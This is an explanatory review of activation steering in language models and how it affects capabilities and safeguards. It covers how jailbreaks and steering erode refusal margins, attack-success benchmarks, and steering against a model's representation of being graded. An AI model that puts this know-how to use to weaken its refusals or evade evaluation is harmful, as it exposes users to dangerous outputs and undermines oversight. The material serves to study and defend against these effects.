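# Side effects of safety steering on a language model's capabilities and other safeguards

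## What steering does to a model and how its side effects are measured

Large language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further or by writing instructions into its prompt. They can also steer it by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state while it runs, which makes some behaviour more or less likely. Researchers have steered models to make them hallucinate less, flatter their users less, or stop refusing harmless requests.

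Steering is appealing mostly because it takes few resources. A few hundred examples can be enough to work out which numbers to add to the model's internal state. But that same internal state underlies everything the model does, so a change made for one purpose can affect other things. A model steered towards helpfulness may lose accuracy on exam questions, or start answering dangerous requests that it used to refuse. A side effect is any such change in something other than the behaviour the developer was aiming at. Some side effects are good, as when steering accidentally makes a model refuse a larger share of harmful requests.

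### Activations and the steering formula

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token in the text, the model passes a vector of several thousand numbers through the layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its values on a particular input are called activations. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

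One can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space line up with properties that people can recognise, such as the language of the text or whether the model is about to refuse. Steering exploits this. In the notation of Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, lightly simplified, the operation is:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering coefficient, which sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the behaviour that v represents, a negative α weakens it, and an α of zero leaves the model unchanged. Steering doesn't alter the weights (the numbers the model learnt in training), but every later layer receives h′ instead of h, which changes the probabilities for the next token. Each token the model picks then becomes part of the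 input for the next one, so a small change at one layer can affect the whole answer.

Coefficients from different papers are hard to compare because the size of the push is α times the length of v. A coefficient of 2 with a long vector may disturb the model more than a coefficient of 4 with a short one. The effect also depends on the layer. Researchers therefore try a range of values. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tried five coefficients between 0.5 and 4 and kept the one that gave the widest gap between compliance with harmless requests that look harmful and compliance with harmful ones.

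### Where the vector comes from

The simplest way to get a steering vector is to subtract one average from another. The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives a harmless example in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*. Take a hundred prompts and run each through the model twice, once as it stands and once with the words "respond tersely" at the end. Record the activations at one layer both times. The steering vector is the difference of the two means:

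v = (mean activation with the instruction) − (mean activation without it)

The prompts in both halves cover the same subjects, such as cooking or tax law, so the subject matter largely cancels, leaving whatever the extra words changed consistently. If a developer then adds v to the same layer on a new prompt, the model should answer tersely even without an instruction to do so.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that v contains only terseness. If the instruction also makes answers blunter or less hedged, those differences remain in v after averaging, and the developer adds them too when steering with v.

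Xiong and colleagues used the same method for another innocuous trait, answering in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. They sampled 400 examples with JSON instructions, recorded activations at the last token of each prompt with and without the instruction, averaged the differences, and rescaled the result to a vector u of length one. They then let the coefficient vary with the input. If z̄ is the average value of u·h over prompts that carry the instruction, the coefficient for a given activation is

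c = z̄ − u·h

After the addition, u·h′ equals z̄. The less an activation resembles a request for JSON, the more the addition changes it, and an activation that already resembles one barely changes.

Developers can use more elaborate methods to find a direction to add or subtract. They can train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and use its weights as the vector, or optimise the vector directly so that the model produces the desired answers. They can also use the direction of a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separately interpretable parts.

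### Steering an answer and steering a training run

Developers can apply a steering vector at two different stages. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used both in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, with vectors for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination.

Developers apply inference-time steering while a finished model generates an answer. They subtract the sycophancy vector from the residual stream at one layer, which makes the answer less sycophantic. Turning off the subtraction restores the original model.

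Preventative steering acts during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller body of examples. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn from data that would also teach it to flatter. During fine-tuning the developer adds the sycophancy vector to the residual stream. This looks like the wrong sign, and the reasoning behind it takes a moment to see:

1. Training adjusts the weights to close the gap between what the model produces and what the training examples contain.
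2. With the vector in place, the model is already leaning towards flattery, so that part of the gap is mostly closed.
3. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, then has little reason to write flattery into them, and spends its adjustments on the rest of the data.
4. After training the developer removes the vector. The push towards flattery goes with it, and the weights have learnt less of the trait than they would have otherwise.

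So one method subtracts the same vector that the other adds, and both are meant to produce a less sycophantic model. The following table compares them with the two more familiar ways of changing a model.

| Method | What the developer changes | Weights when the model answers | Vector present when the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Original | No |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The weights | Altered | No |
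| Inference-time steering | The activations, during the answer | Original | Yes |
| Preventative steering | The activations, during fine-tuning, which then shapes the weights | Altered | No |

The natural baseline for measuring the side effects of inference-time steering is the unsteered model. For preventative steering, it is a model that went through the same fine-tuning with a steering coefficient of zero, because fine-tuning can itself weaken or strengthen refusals. Tang and colleagues ran that baseline and then raised the coefficient to 3 in steps of 0.25. If they had compared the steered model only with the original, they could not have separated the effect of the vector from the effect of the fine-tuning data.

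Prompting also changes activations, since the model computes them from its input. Prompting needs no access to the model's internals, and Goedecke argues that it works better than steering for most simple tasks, such as getting a shorter answer. Readers of his essay replied that steering can change some behaviours, including refusal, that training has fixed and prompts do not easily change. If they are right, this ability is the strongest reason to use steering and also a reason to monitor its effects on safeguards.

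### Who steers models outside the laboratory

There is little public documentation of steering in commercial products, though the system card for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 comes close to providing some. Anthropic published the card, a long document of safety tests and disclosures, when it released the model to the general public on 9 June 2026. In the original text, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog the next day, Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier language-model development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. It would do this "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (fine-tuning that trains only a small set of weights). Anthropic would not notify users of the limits, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

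Researchers and developers protested within hours, and on 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguards only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The company replaced them with a rule that sends such requests to a less capable model.

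Anthropic built a safeguard for a live product and named steering vectors among the available methods. The phrase "methods such as" does not specify which methods it ran, so the episode does not prove that a steering vector was ever applied to a customer's request. The safeguard was also unusual because it was meant to reduce capability. Even so, Anthropic recorded an unintended effect. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, along with what the company calls apparent distress, in Claude Mythos 5, the restricted-access model that shares Fable 5's weights. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

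Other public examples are demonstrations or tools. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a research demo that was online for 24 hours, was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the conversation was about. Anthropic also steers models in tests before release. Its experiments on Mythos 5 included steering against the model's internal representation of being graded. The interpretability company Goodfire sells access to Ember, a hosted service that lets customers steer two open Llama models by turning features up or down. Goodfire's announcement lists early users, including the retailer Rakuten, but does not show that any of them steered a public product.

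Goedecke, writing before the Fable 5 release, gave three reasons for the scarcity. A large developer that wants different behaviour can train for it, customers who reach a model over the internet have no access to its activations, and open models were, until recently, too weak to be worth steering. These are one engineer's opinions, though they fit the public record reasonably well. They also help explain why Goyal and Daumé, Tang and colleagues, and Xiong and colleagues all worked on open models. Those models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters (the individual weights), which is small by current standards, and it is uncertain whether the findings apply to the largest commercial systems.

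### Three ways for steering to stay on target

A steering method should change the behaviour it targets, which researchers call efficacy, and leave everything else unchanged, which Goyal and Daumé call specificity. They divide specificity into three parts, and one of their cases illustrates all three.

Suppose a user asks a model how to make a realistic-looking prop knife for a play, and the model refuses because the request resembles a dangerous one. To correct this over-refusal, the developer steers the model towards compliance. Efficacy here means whether the model now helps with the prop knife.

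General specificity concerns whether the steered model keeps abilities unrelated to refusal, such as writing fluent sentences and answering as many exam questions correctly as before. Control specificity concerns whether it keeps its behaviour on requests close to the target. For example, a model that has become more willing to discuss prop knives may also have become more willing to explain how to build a bomb. Robust specificity concerns whether the model still refuses such harmful requests when a user puts them inside a jailbreak, a text written to get past the model's refusal. The developer checks whether the steered model refuses these as reliably as the unsteered one did.

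For each of these Goyal and Daumé report a simple difference,

Δ = m(M′) − m(M)

where M is the original model, M′ is the steered model and m is whichever score is in question, arranged so that higher is better. A Δ near zero means that steering left that property alone.

Robust specificity is easy to confuse with the more familiar question of whether steering still works on new kinds of input. If a vector fixes over-refusal on one set of harmless requests and also on another, that is good evidence of efficacy, but it doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests in disguise.

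The framework also covers cases that don't involve refusal. Goyal and Daumé steered models to trust a supplied document when it contradicts what they learnt in training. The neighbouring behaviour is answering correctly from memory when there is no document. The hard test is whether the model still answers correctly when given an irrelevant document, because a model steered to rely on documents could easily rely on the wrong ones.

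Researchers have mostly tested the first kind of specificity. Goyal and Daumé tabulated twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included some check on fluency or benchmark accuracy, two included at least a partial check on closely related behaviour, and none tested that behaviour under adversarial input. This gap matters because, in Goyal and Daumé's own over-refusal experiments, behaviour under adversarial input was what worsened most consistently.

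### What the benchmarks count

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scored by the share of questions the model answers correctly. Researchers often pair it with GSM8K, a set of math problems that the model has to work through in its own words, and with perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model and serves as a rough gauge of fluency. All three relate to general specificity, but a model could keep the same MMLU score even if it no longer refused any requests.

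HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, 400 in the version that Xiong and colleagues used. A separate fine-tuned model classifies each answer by whether it is both harmful and responsive to the request. The attack success rate is the share of requests that receive such an answer, so a lower rate is safer. StrongREJECT also consists of harmful requests, but its judge scores each answer against a rubric, so a vague answer can score differently from a detailed one. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

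XSTest is designed to detect exaggerated caution, and it contains both harmless prompts that look dangerous and prompts that really are unsafe. More compliance is better on the harmless prompts but worse on the unsafe ones, so a reported rise in XSTest compliance can be interpreted only if we know which prompts were used. Tang and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts and had GPT-4 sort the answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal.

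Refusal rate, attack success rate and harmfulness measure different things, and steering can change one a lot while barely changing another, so reporting only one can mislead. In an invented example, a model receives 100 harmful requests. Before steering, it refuses 90 and gives detailed harmful answers to the other 10, which average 0.9 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. After steering, it refuses only 60. Of the other 40 answers, 15 are garbled or irrelevant, and 25 are harmful but mostly vague, averaging 0.4. The refusal rate has fallen by 30 percentage points and the attack success rate has risen by 15, but average harmfulness over all 100 requests has risen only from 0.09 to 0.10, if refusals and garbled answers count as zero.

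The method of detecting refusals adds its own errors. Goyal and Daumé count an answer as compliant if it lacks stock refusal phrases, and separately use Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful content, to judge whether the answer is harmful. The second check matters because phrase matching can mislabel an answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then supplies everything the user asked for. Phrase matching can also count incoherent text, which strong steering can produce, as compliant. Because of such errors, Tang and colleagues spot-checked their judges' labels by hand.

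An attack success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. Xiong and colleagues separate the plain benchmark, in which the model receives each harmful request as written, from adaptive attacks, in which a program repeatedly revises the request based on the model's answers. Goyal and Daumé combined 25 existing jailbreak texts with 100 harmful requests to make 2,500 test cases. Rates from these different setups are not comparable, even when they have the same name.

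Finally, changes in percentages can be reported in absolute or relative terms. If attack success goes from 8% to 12%, it has risen by four percentage points in absolute terms and by 50% in relative terms. Goyal and Daumé give absolute changes in their results table and relative ones in much of their discussion, so the same finding can look almost twice as large in one place as in the other.

### A worked example: the refusal margin

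A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how steering could weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks while leaving its refusal of plain harmful requests intact.

Let h be the model's activation vector for a request, and let w be a refusal direction, which separates the activations of requests the model refuses from those of requests it answers. Suppose the model refuses whenever w·h is above 0. Then w·h is a refusal margin, which measures how far a request lies on the refusing side. Suppose also that a direct harmful request scores 3.0, while the same request in disguise scores 1.0 because it looks more innocent. The unsteered model refuses both.

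Now the developer adds a steering vector v, meant for some other purpose, with α = 4. Let v and w both have length one, so that w·v is the cosine of the angle between them, and let that cosine be −0.4. The vector points slightly away from refusal. Then

w·h′ = w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v) = w·h + 4 × (−0.4) = w·h − 1.6

Steering lowers both scores by 1.6. The direct request drops from 3.0 to 1.4, and the model still refuses it. The disguised request drops from 1.0 to −0.6, and the model answers it. In Goyal and Daumé's terms, steering preserves control specificity but not robust specificity.

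The model stops refusing the disguised request once α reaches 2.5, but it refuses the direct one until α reaches 7.5. Between those values, a developer who tested only direct requests would miss the damage, because they would find no change in what the model refuses. With a cosine of +0.4, every score would instead rise by 1.6, so a harmless request that had scored −1.0 would score 0.6, and the model would refuse it.

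Some evidence supports the assumption that disguised requests start with a smaller margin. Goyal and Daumé plotted activations from layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and found that harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak text lay markedly closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. This evidence comes from one layer of one model, and the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two. Xiong and colleagues similarly reason that steering for convenience can use up a "safety margin".

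In a real model, refusal may not depend on a single linear boundary in the activations, and the layers after the steered one can amplify or dampen a shift differently for different requests. Researchers need to measure the cosine between v and w rather than assume it. If it were exactly zero, steering would change neither score at the steered layer, and any change in what the model refused would have to come from later layers or from some feature of refusal that w does not capture.

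## What steering costs in knowledge and benchmark scores

In 2025, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program found that steering a model against hallucination can make it do much worse on a test of knowledge. The steering also suppressed true facts that the model had just learnt, and the size of the loss depended on whether they steered the model during training or afterwards.

### Teaching a model new facts

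The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts about events that happened after its training data ended. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the facts and turn each one into 20 question-and-answer conversations for training. They then tested the model's accuracy on the new facts by asking about each one in wording that had not appeared in training. To measure hallucination, they asked the model a separate set of 20 questions ten times each, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100. They measured general knowledge with MMLU.

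Before training, Qwen got about 6% of the new facts right, because a few of the events could be guessed from earlier ones. After training, it got 93% right but also hallucinated more.

The researchers had predicted this rise in hallucination. Qwen's earlier training supports neither a real event from last year nor an invented one, so fine-tuning on the new facts rewards the model for confidently stating things that its earlier training doesn't support. The model can learn to do this narrowly, by memorising the 1,000 facts, or broadly, by becoming more likely to state anything it is uncertain about. The rise in hallucination suggests that it did some of both.

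They then steered with a hallucination vector at every layer, either subtracting it while the fine-tuned model answered or adding it during fine-tuning. In each case they looked for the coefficient that returned the hallucination score to its original value of about 20.

| Condition | Steering coefficient | Accuracy on new facts | Share of the training gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | about 6% | – |
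| Fine-tuned, no steering | 0 | 93% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, then inference-time steering | 2.0 | 37% | 36% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% | 84% |

The last column divides the remaining improvement over 6% by the full improvement of 87 percentage points. The two coefficients can't be compared, since one acts on answers and the other on training. The comparison between the models is fair because both ended up with the same hallucination score.

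Subtracting the vector suppresses truths as well as falsehoods, possibly because the vector comes from differences in the model's activations, which may not mark which unfamiliar statements are true. If the vector mostly represents a readiness to state uncertain things, subtracting it makes the model less likely to state either invented events or newly learnt ones. The facts are still in the weights, so turning off the subtraction would bring accuracy back to 93%.

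Part of the loss probably came from more general damage to the model, since inference-time steering also substantially reduced accuracy on MMLU, which tests knowledge acquired long before the fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall to 37% came from each cause. Sorting the wrong answers into noncommittal ones and confident but false ones could show this.

Preventative steering avoids most of this because the weights can learn the facts without shifting as much toward a general tendency to state uncertain things. MMLU accuracy held up across the coefficients the researchers tried. Accuracy on the new facts still fell by 14 points, and this loss can't be reversed by turning off a subtraction, because the method doesn't use one. The model may have learnt to produce some facts only when the vector was present and lost them when the researchers removed it, though they did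 not test that explanation.

These results come from one small model, with hallucination judged on 20 questions. But the gap between 37% and 79% is large, and a developer adding recent knowledge to a similar model would have good reason to steer during training.

### Preventative steering on harmless data

A developer won't always know whether a dataset teaches a bad trait. They could apply preventative steering every time as a precaution, but this is sensible only if steering does no harm when the dataset doesn't teach one.

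The same researchers tested this by fine-tuning the model on three datasets, with and without steering by vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The first dataset contained medical mistakes and was known to induce bad traits. The second contained ordinary medical conversations and did not induce them. The third contained answers Qwen had written itself, so training on them should hardly change the model.

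Fine-tuning on the two harmless datasets without steering did not worsen any of the traits. With preventative steering, the evil score stayed at about zero, while the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their ordinary levels to about zero. MMLU scores barely changed.

That is reassuring about general knowledge, but the steering clearly changed the model. A plausible explanation is that, with the sycophancy vector in place, the model is more flattering than the harmless training examples, so the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the flattery. That adjustment remains when the developer removes the vector, so the model flatters less than it did before training.

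A hallucination score of zero is harder to interpret than a drop in flattery, which seems purely beneficial. A model can score zero either by answering without making anything up or by declining to answer whenever it is slightly unsure. MMLU doesn't distinguish between these because its questions are multiple choice. It also doesn't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests, which Tang and colleagues later tested directly.

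### Clamping a refusal feature

Strengthening refusal can cause far larger losses, as O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues found with Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after the sixth layer. To find a feature connected with refusal, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They raised each of these separately on 250 test prompts and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently.

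They then clamped the refusal feature, fixing its activation at a constant value whatever the input. Requests for a recipe and for a weapon both reach the later layers with the feature's activation raised. The effects at two clamp values appear below, next to those of a plain safety instruction in the system prompt. Wild Guard is a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them adversarial, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

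| Measure | Unsteered | Safety instruction | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of unsafe Wild Guard prompts | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refusal of safe Wild Guard prompts | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success of multi-turn jailbreaks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

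The clamp made the model safer, but also made it refuse a large share of harmless requests and get many more exam questions wrong. The MMLU loss at a clamp value of 12 is worse than it looks, because guessing among four options gets 25% right. Unsteered Phi-3 Mini scored about 44 points above guessing, and the steered model scored 11 points above.

The steered model's accuracy fell even in subjects unrelated to danger, such as math. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the drop. On MMLU, the steered model had become much more likely to answer C than any other option.

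O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the loss of accuracy was specific to refusal by amplifying another feature, which made the model talk about Western philosophy. This could reduce accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature did. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered its MMLU score, from 68.0% to 59.1%. The damage therefore seems to come more from forcing a feature to an unusual level than from a specific link between safety and knowledge, although the researchers say they have no explanation of the mechanism.

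Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published a few weeks earlier, shows in more detail how the effects depend on steering strength. The researchers steered 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or political views, by adding a constant in the direction of each feature, with steering factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on a set of medical research questions stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Roughly the same range worked for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

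Steering within the range still affected answers on unrelated topics. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10%, but it also raised age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than a feature for immigration did. Prompting can have similar side effects. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) reports that when prompts told the model to hold a particular view on abortion, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%, depending on the view.

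### What later comparisons found

Both of those studies date from 2024 and used models that are now old. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (early 2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a request such as "be funny" and chooses which SAE features to change. They ran it on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using 14 requested styles and 171 MMLU questions, and had the models reason in writing before answering.

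With steering, accuracy fell from 64% to 46% on the smaller model and from 86% to 73% on the larger one. Requesting the same style in the prompt did not reduce accuracy, though it changed the style somewhat less. Auto Steer also lowered the average coherence of the smaller model's reasoning, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, from 4.6 to 2.2 on a five-point scale.

Scores varied widely around the averages. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 61% when steered to be concise, but fell to 25% when steered to be "educational". Sprejer and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark it in the required format. That is a fair way to score a tool that people are supposed to use, but it means some of the loss reflects garbled output, and the scores don't establish that the model lost knowledge.

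Sprejer and colleagues expect their results to extend to similar feature-based methods, but there is some evidence against that. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) added the direction of a single SAE feature to Gemma-2-9B, and its accuracy on a set of competition math problems barely changed, going from 50.4% to 49.6%. The steering was also rather weak. When they used it to impose simple rules, such as answering in lowercase, the model complied 19% of the time, compared with 90% when the rule was in the prompt.

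The number of tokens steered also matters. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compares a new steering method with an existing one on MMLU. The two scored about the same when they steered only the last token of the prompt. When steering every token, the existing method at its best settings made the model produce strings resembling web addresses.

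The later work supports the 2024 finding that feature steering can badly damage a model, but does not show that it must. The large losses came with interventions strong enough to change behaviour a great deal. Weak interventions did little damage, but often had little effect on behaviour.

### Vectors that leave MMLU almost unchanged

Many papers report no meaningful loss. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) optimised each steering vector for Llama-2-7B to make answers that showed a chosen trait more likely and opposite answers less likely. They then tested the model on MMLU with four of the vectors, for traits such as power-seeking and wealth-seeking. The model scored 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with steering coefficients of −1 and 1.

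The largest difference amounts to about nine of the 1,710 questions that Cao and colleagues used (30 from each of 57 subjects), which is no sign of damage. But they chose these four vectors because they presumed them to be unrelated to knowledge, and elsewhere in the paper they used a coefficient of 2 to get the most striking changes in personality. The four also did not include a vector that raised the share of malicious questions the model answered from 0% to 73%. The result shows that steering can leave MMLU scores unharmed, but it is little evidence about stronger steering or about vectors closer to knowledge or refusal.

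*Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) tested vectors of that kind on the same model, with worse results. It used a version of MMLU with two options per question and scored the model by the average probability it assigned to the right one. The unsteered model scored 63.6. Simple mean-difference vectors for sycophancy and hallucination left the score at 64.0, but the refusal vector reduced it to 59.5. Because guessing earns 50, the refusal vector cut the model's advantage over guessing from 13.6 points to 9.5, a loss of 30%.

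A low starting score can also hide harm from steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that the effect of steering on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, is typically below 5%. But one of the six models scored 22% on MMLU before steering, which is worse than random guessing. Steering could hardly lower that score further, so a steady score doesn't show whether steering harmed the model.

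### What a multiple-choice score misses

In the fact-learning experiment, preventative steering left MMLU scores intact while accuracy on the new facts dropped from 93% to 79%. MMLU tests knowledge the model already had, so checking it alone would have missed the drop.

The usual ways of scoring a steered model's knowledge also leave out most of what the model does when people use it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) and *MetaSteer* (2026) compute the score from the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, without having it write an answer. The MetaSteer evaluation also switches off the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models. This kind of test takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it can't measure how small errors build up when a steered model writes a long answer.

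Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, saw errors of this kind in conversation. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty or compassion while a system prompt told it to be deceptive or dismissive. At well-chosen settings, adding the same vector to every token gave coherent single replies, but over conversations of five or ten turns the model repeated itself heavily, both within and across replies. Two methods that steered only some tokens produced much less repetition.

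Fluency measures can miss losses in reasoning ability. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports on vectors meant to stop models from judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Perplexity, a measure of fluency, changed by no more than a few percent. On ProntoQA, a test of multi-step deduction not used to tune the vectors, a Llama model improved by 8.1% and a Qwen model by 5.2%, while a Gemma model got 16.1% worse. A developer using Gemma could not have predicted that drop from the fluency scores or the other two models' results.

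Steering can lower a model's score much more on one benchmark than on another. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reports one comparison in which a method used to strengthen refusal reduced one accuracy score from 0.64 to zero and another from 0.50 to 0.42.

MMLU can also make steering look more harmful than other benchmarks do. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped the refusal feature at 12, Phi-3 Mini kept 43% of its GSM8K score but only a quarter of its MMLU advantage over guessing. The drift towards answering C probably explains part of the difference, since a bias towards one letter lowers a multiple-choice score but doesn't affect math problems with numerical answers. MMLU is therefore unreliable in both directions. A stable score is only weak evidence that steering did no damage, though a large fall is good evidence that it did.

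### Reasoning, tools and agents

Better evidence would come from the long tasks that people now give to models, but there is little of it. Cai and colleagues surveyed seven earlier steering benchmarks and found that none tested control over the length of reasoning and only one dealt with agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions.

Their own benchmark includes one clear test of a side effect. They built vectors from pairs of long and short solutions to the same math problems, then used them to shorten models' reasoning. On Llama-3.1-8B, the mean-difference vector shortened the reasoning by 19%, and accuracy fell from 50.6% to 30.6%. Shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop, because asking for short reasoning in the prompt cut the length by 30% and left accuracy at 47.2%. On Qwen3-8B, the same kind of vector didn't reduce accuracy, but it shortened the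 reasoning by only 3%.

By contrast, the earlier *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering greatly shortened reasoning while maintaining accuracy on MMLU and on the easiest level of a math test. Those models were trained to reason at length before answering, and such models tend to reason more than simple questions require, so steering could remove unneeded words. Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model and was working on harder problems, probably produced fewer unneeded words.

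The agent results are more encouraging. Cai and colleagues steered models to make better decisions about when to call a tool, when to ask the user for missing details, and when to do neither. In 600 multi-turn conversations, Qwen's success rate rose from 8.3% to 10.5% with the best vector, and Llama's from 3% to 7%. But these vectors were meant to improve tool use, so the experiment doesn't show how steering for honesty or politeness affects an agent. With success rates this low, it would also be hard to detect much harm.

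*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) gives a clearer example of steering that changes one behaviour without harming related abilities. A single vector moved Qwen3-4B's tool-call rate from near zero to at least 79% for a search engine, a calculator and Python, and the calls remained well formed. On factual questions with live search, steering also improved the balance between accuracy and cost, largely because the unsteered model rarely searched for obscure facts it did not know.

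Coding remains the least studied area. Cai and colleagues do not ask steered models to write programs, and the one agent benchmark in their survey uses records of coding agents but focuses on detecting and preventing unsafe actions. Neither their tests nor that benchmark measures whether a programming agent steered for some other purpose still writes working code.

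## Preventative steering and refusal: the 2026 audit

In Chen and Arditi's fact-learning experiment (*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, 2025), the model trained with preventative steering learned most of the new facts and kept nearly all of its general knowledge. But they did not check whether it still refused harmful requests. Tang and colleagues tested this using vectors for hallucination and sycophancy.

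Attack success fell steeply on all three tested models with the hallucination vector. It changed much less with the sycophancy vector, rising on some benchmarks and falling on others. The hallucination training data had probably weakened the models' refusals, so the steep fall may only mean that steering limited that damage.

### What they trained and measured

Tang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plus Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to see whether the results held for a larger model. They fine-tuned each model on data that taught one of the two traits, while adding that trait's vector at one layer. Coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25 gave 13 versions of each model for each trait, or 78 in all. The six with a coefficient of zero are the baselines.

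The auditors took the layers for the two smaller models from earlier work, including *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026). On the smaller Qwen, which has 28 layers, they steered layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination. On Llama they steered layer 16 for both. They had no published choice to follow for the larger Qwen, which has 48 layers, so they matched the relative depths used in the smaller Qwen and steered layer 34 for sycophancy and layer 27 for hallucination. These may not be the best layers, which could account for some of that model's results.

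The 2026 audit tested every version on HarmBench, StrongREJECT, the unsafe prompts from XSTest, and MMLU. It also scored how strongly each version showed the trait and how coherent its answers were.

| Trait and model | HarmBench attack success, coefficient 0 | HarmBench attack success, coefficient 3 | Trait score, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
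| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Without steering, all six trait scores were between 89% and 100%.

### Hallucination steering

In the table, refusal did not change most where steering suppressed the trait most. Steering Llama against hallucination lowered its hallucination score by at most about five points, since the score ended at 94.6%, but attack success fell by 39 points. Steering it against sycophancy produced by far the largest drop in a trait score, but attack success rose slightly.

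Most of the safety improvement came at coefficients up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% on every model. Tang and colleagues conclude that the hallucination vector affects refusal more strongly than hallucination itself. That may be true, but the two percentages measure different things. A model that has learnt to invent answers very readily could become much less inclined to do so and still invent one almost every time. Its decisions about refusal might be closer to the threshold between refusing and complying, so a change of similar size inside the model would reverse many more of them.

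Either way, the usual checks would have missed the change. MMLU accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points across any of the six sets of runs, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly.

StrongREJECT scores fell along with HarmBench attack success. Compliance with the unsafe XSTest prompts fell less, levelling off at roughly 25–30% on the smaller Qwen and 37–43% on the larger one, even when the model gave harmful answers to only about one HarmBench request in twenty.

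The models still invented answers and complied with some unsafe prompts, so the drop in attack success can't have come from refusing everything. They may still have over-refused to a lesser degree, as Phi-3 Mini did when its refusal feature was clamped. Tang and colleagues did not run the harmless XSTest prompts, which would have detected this.

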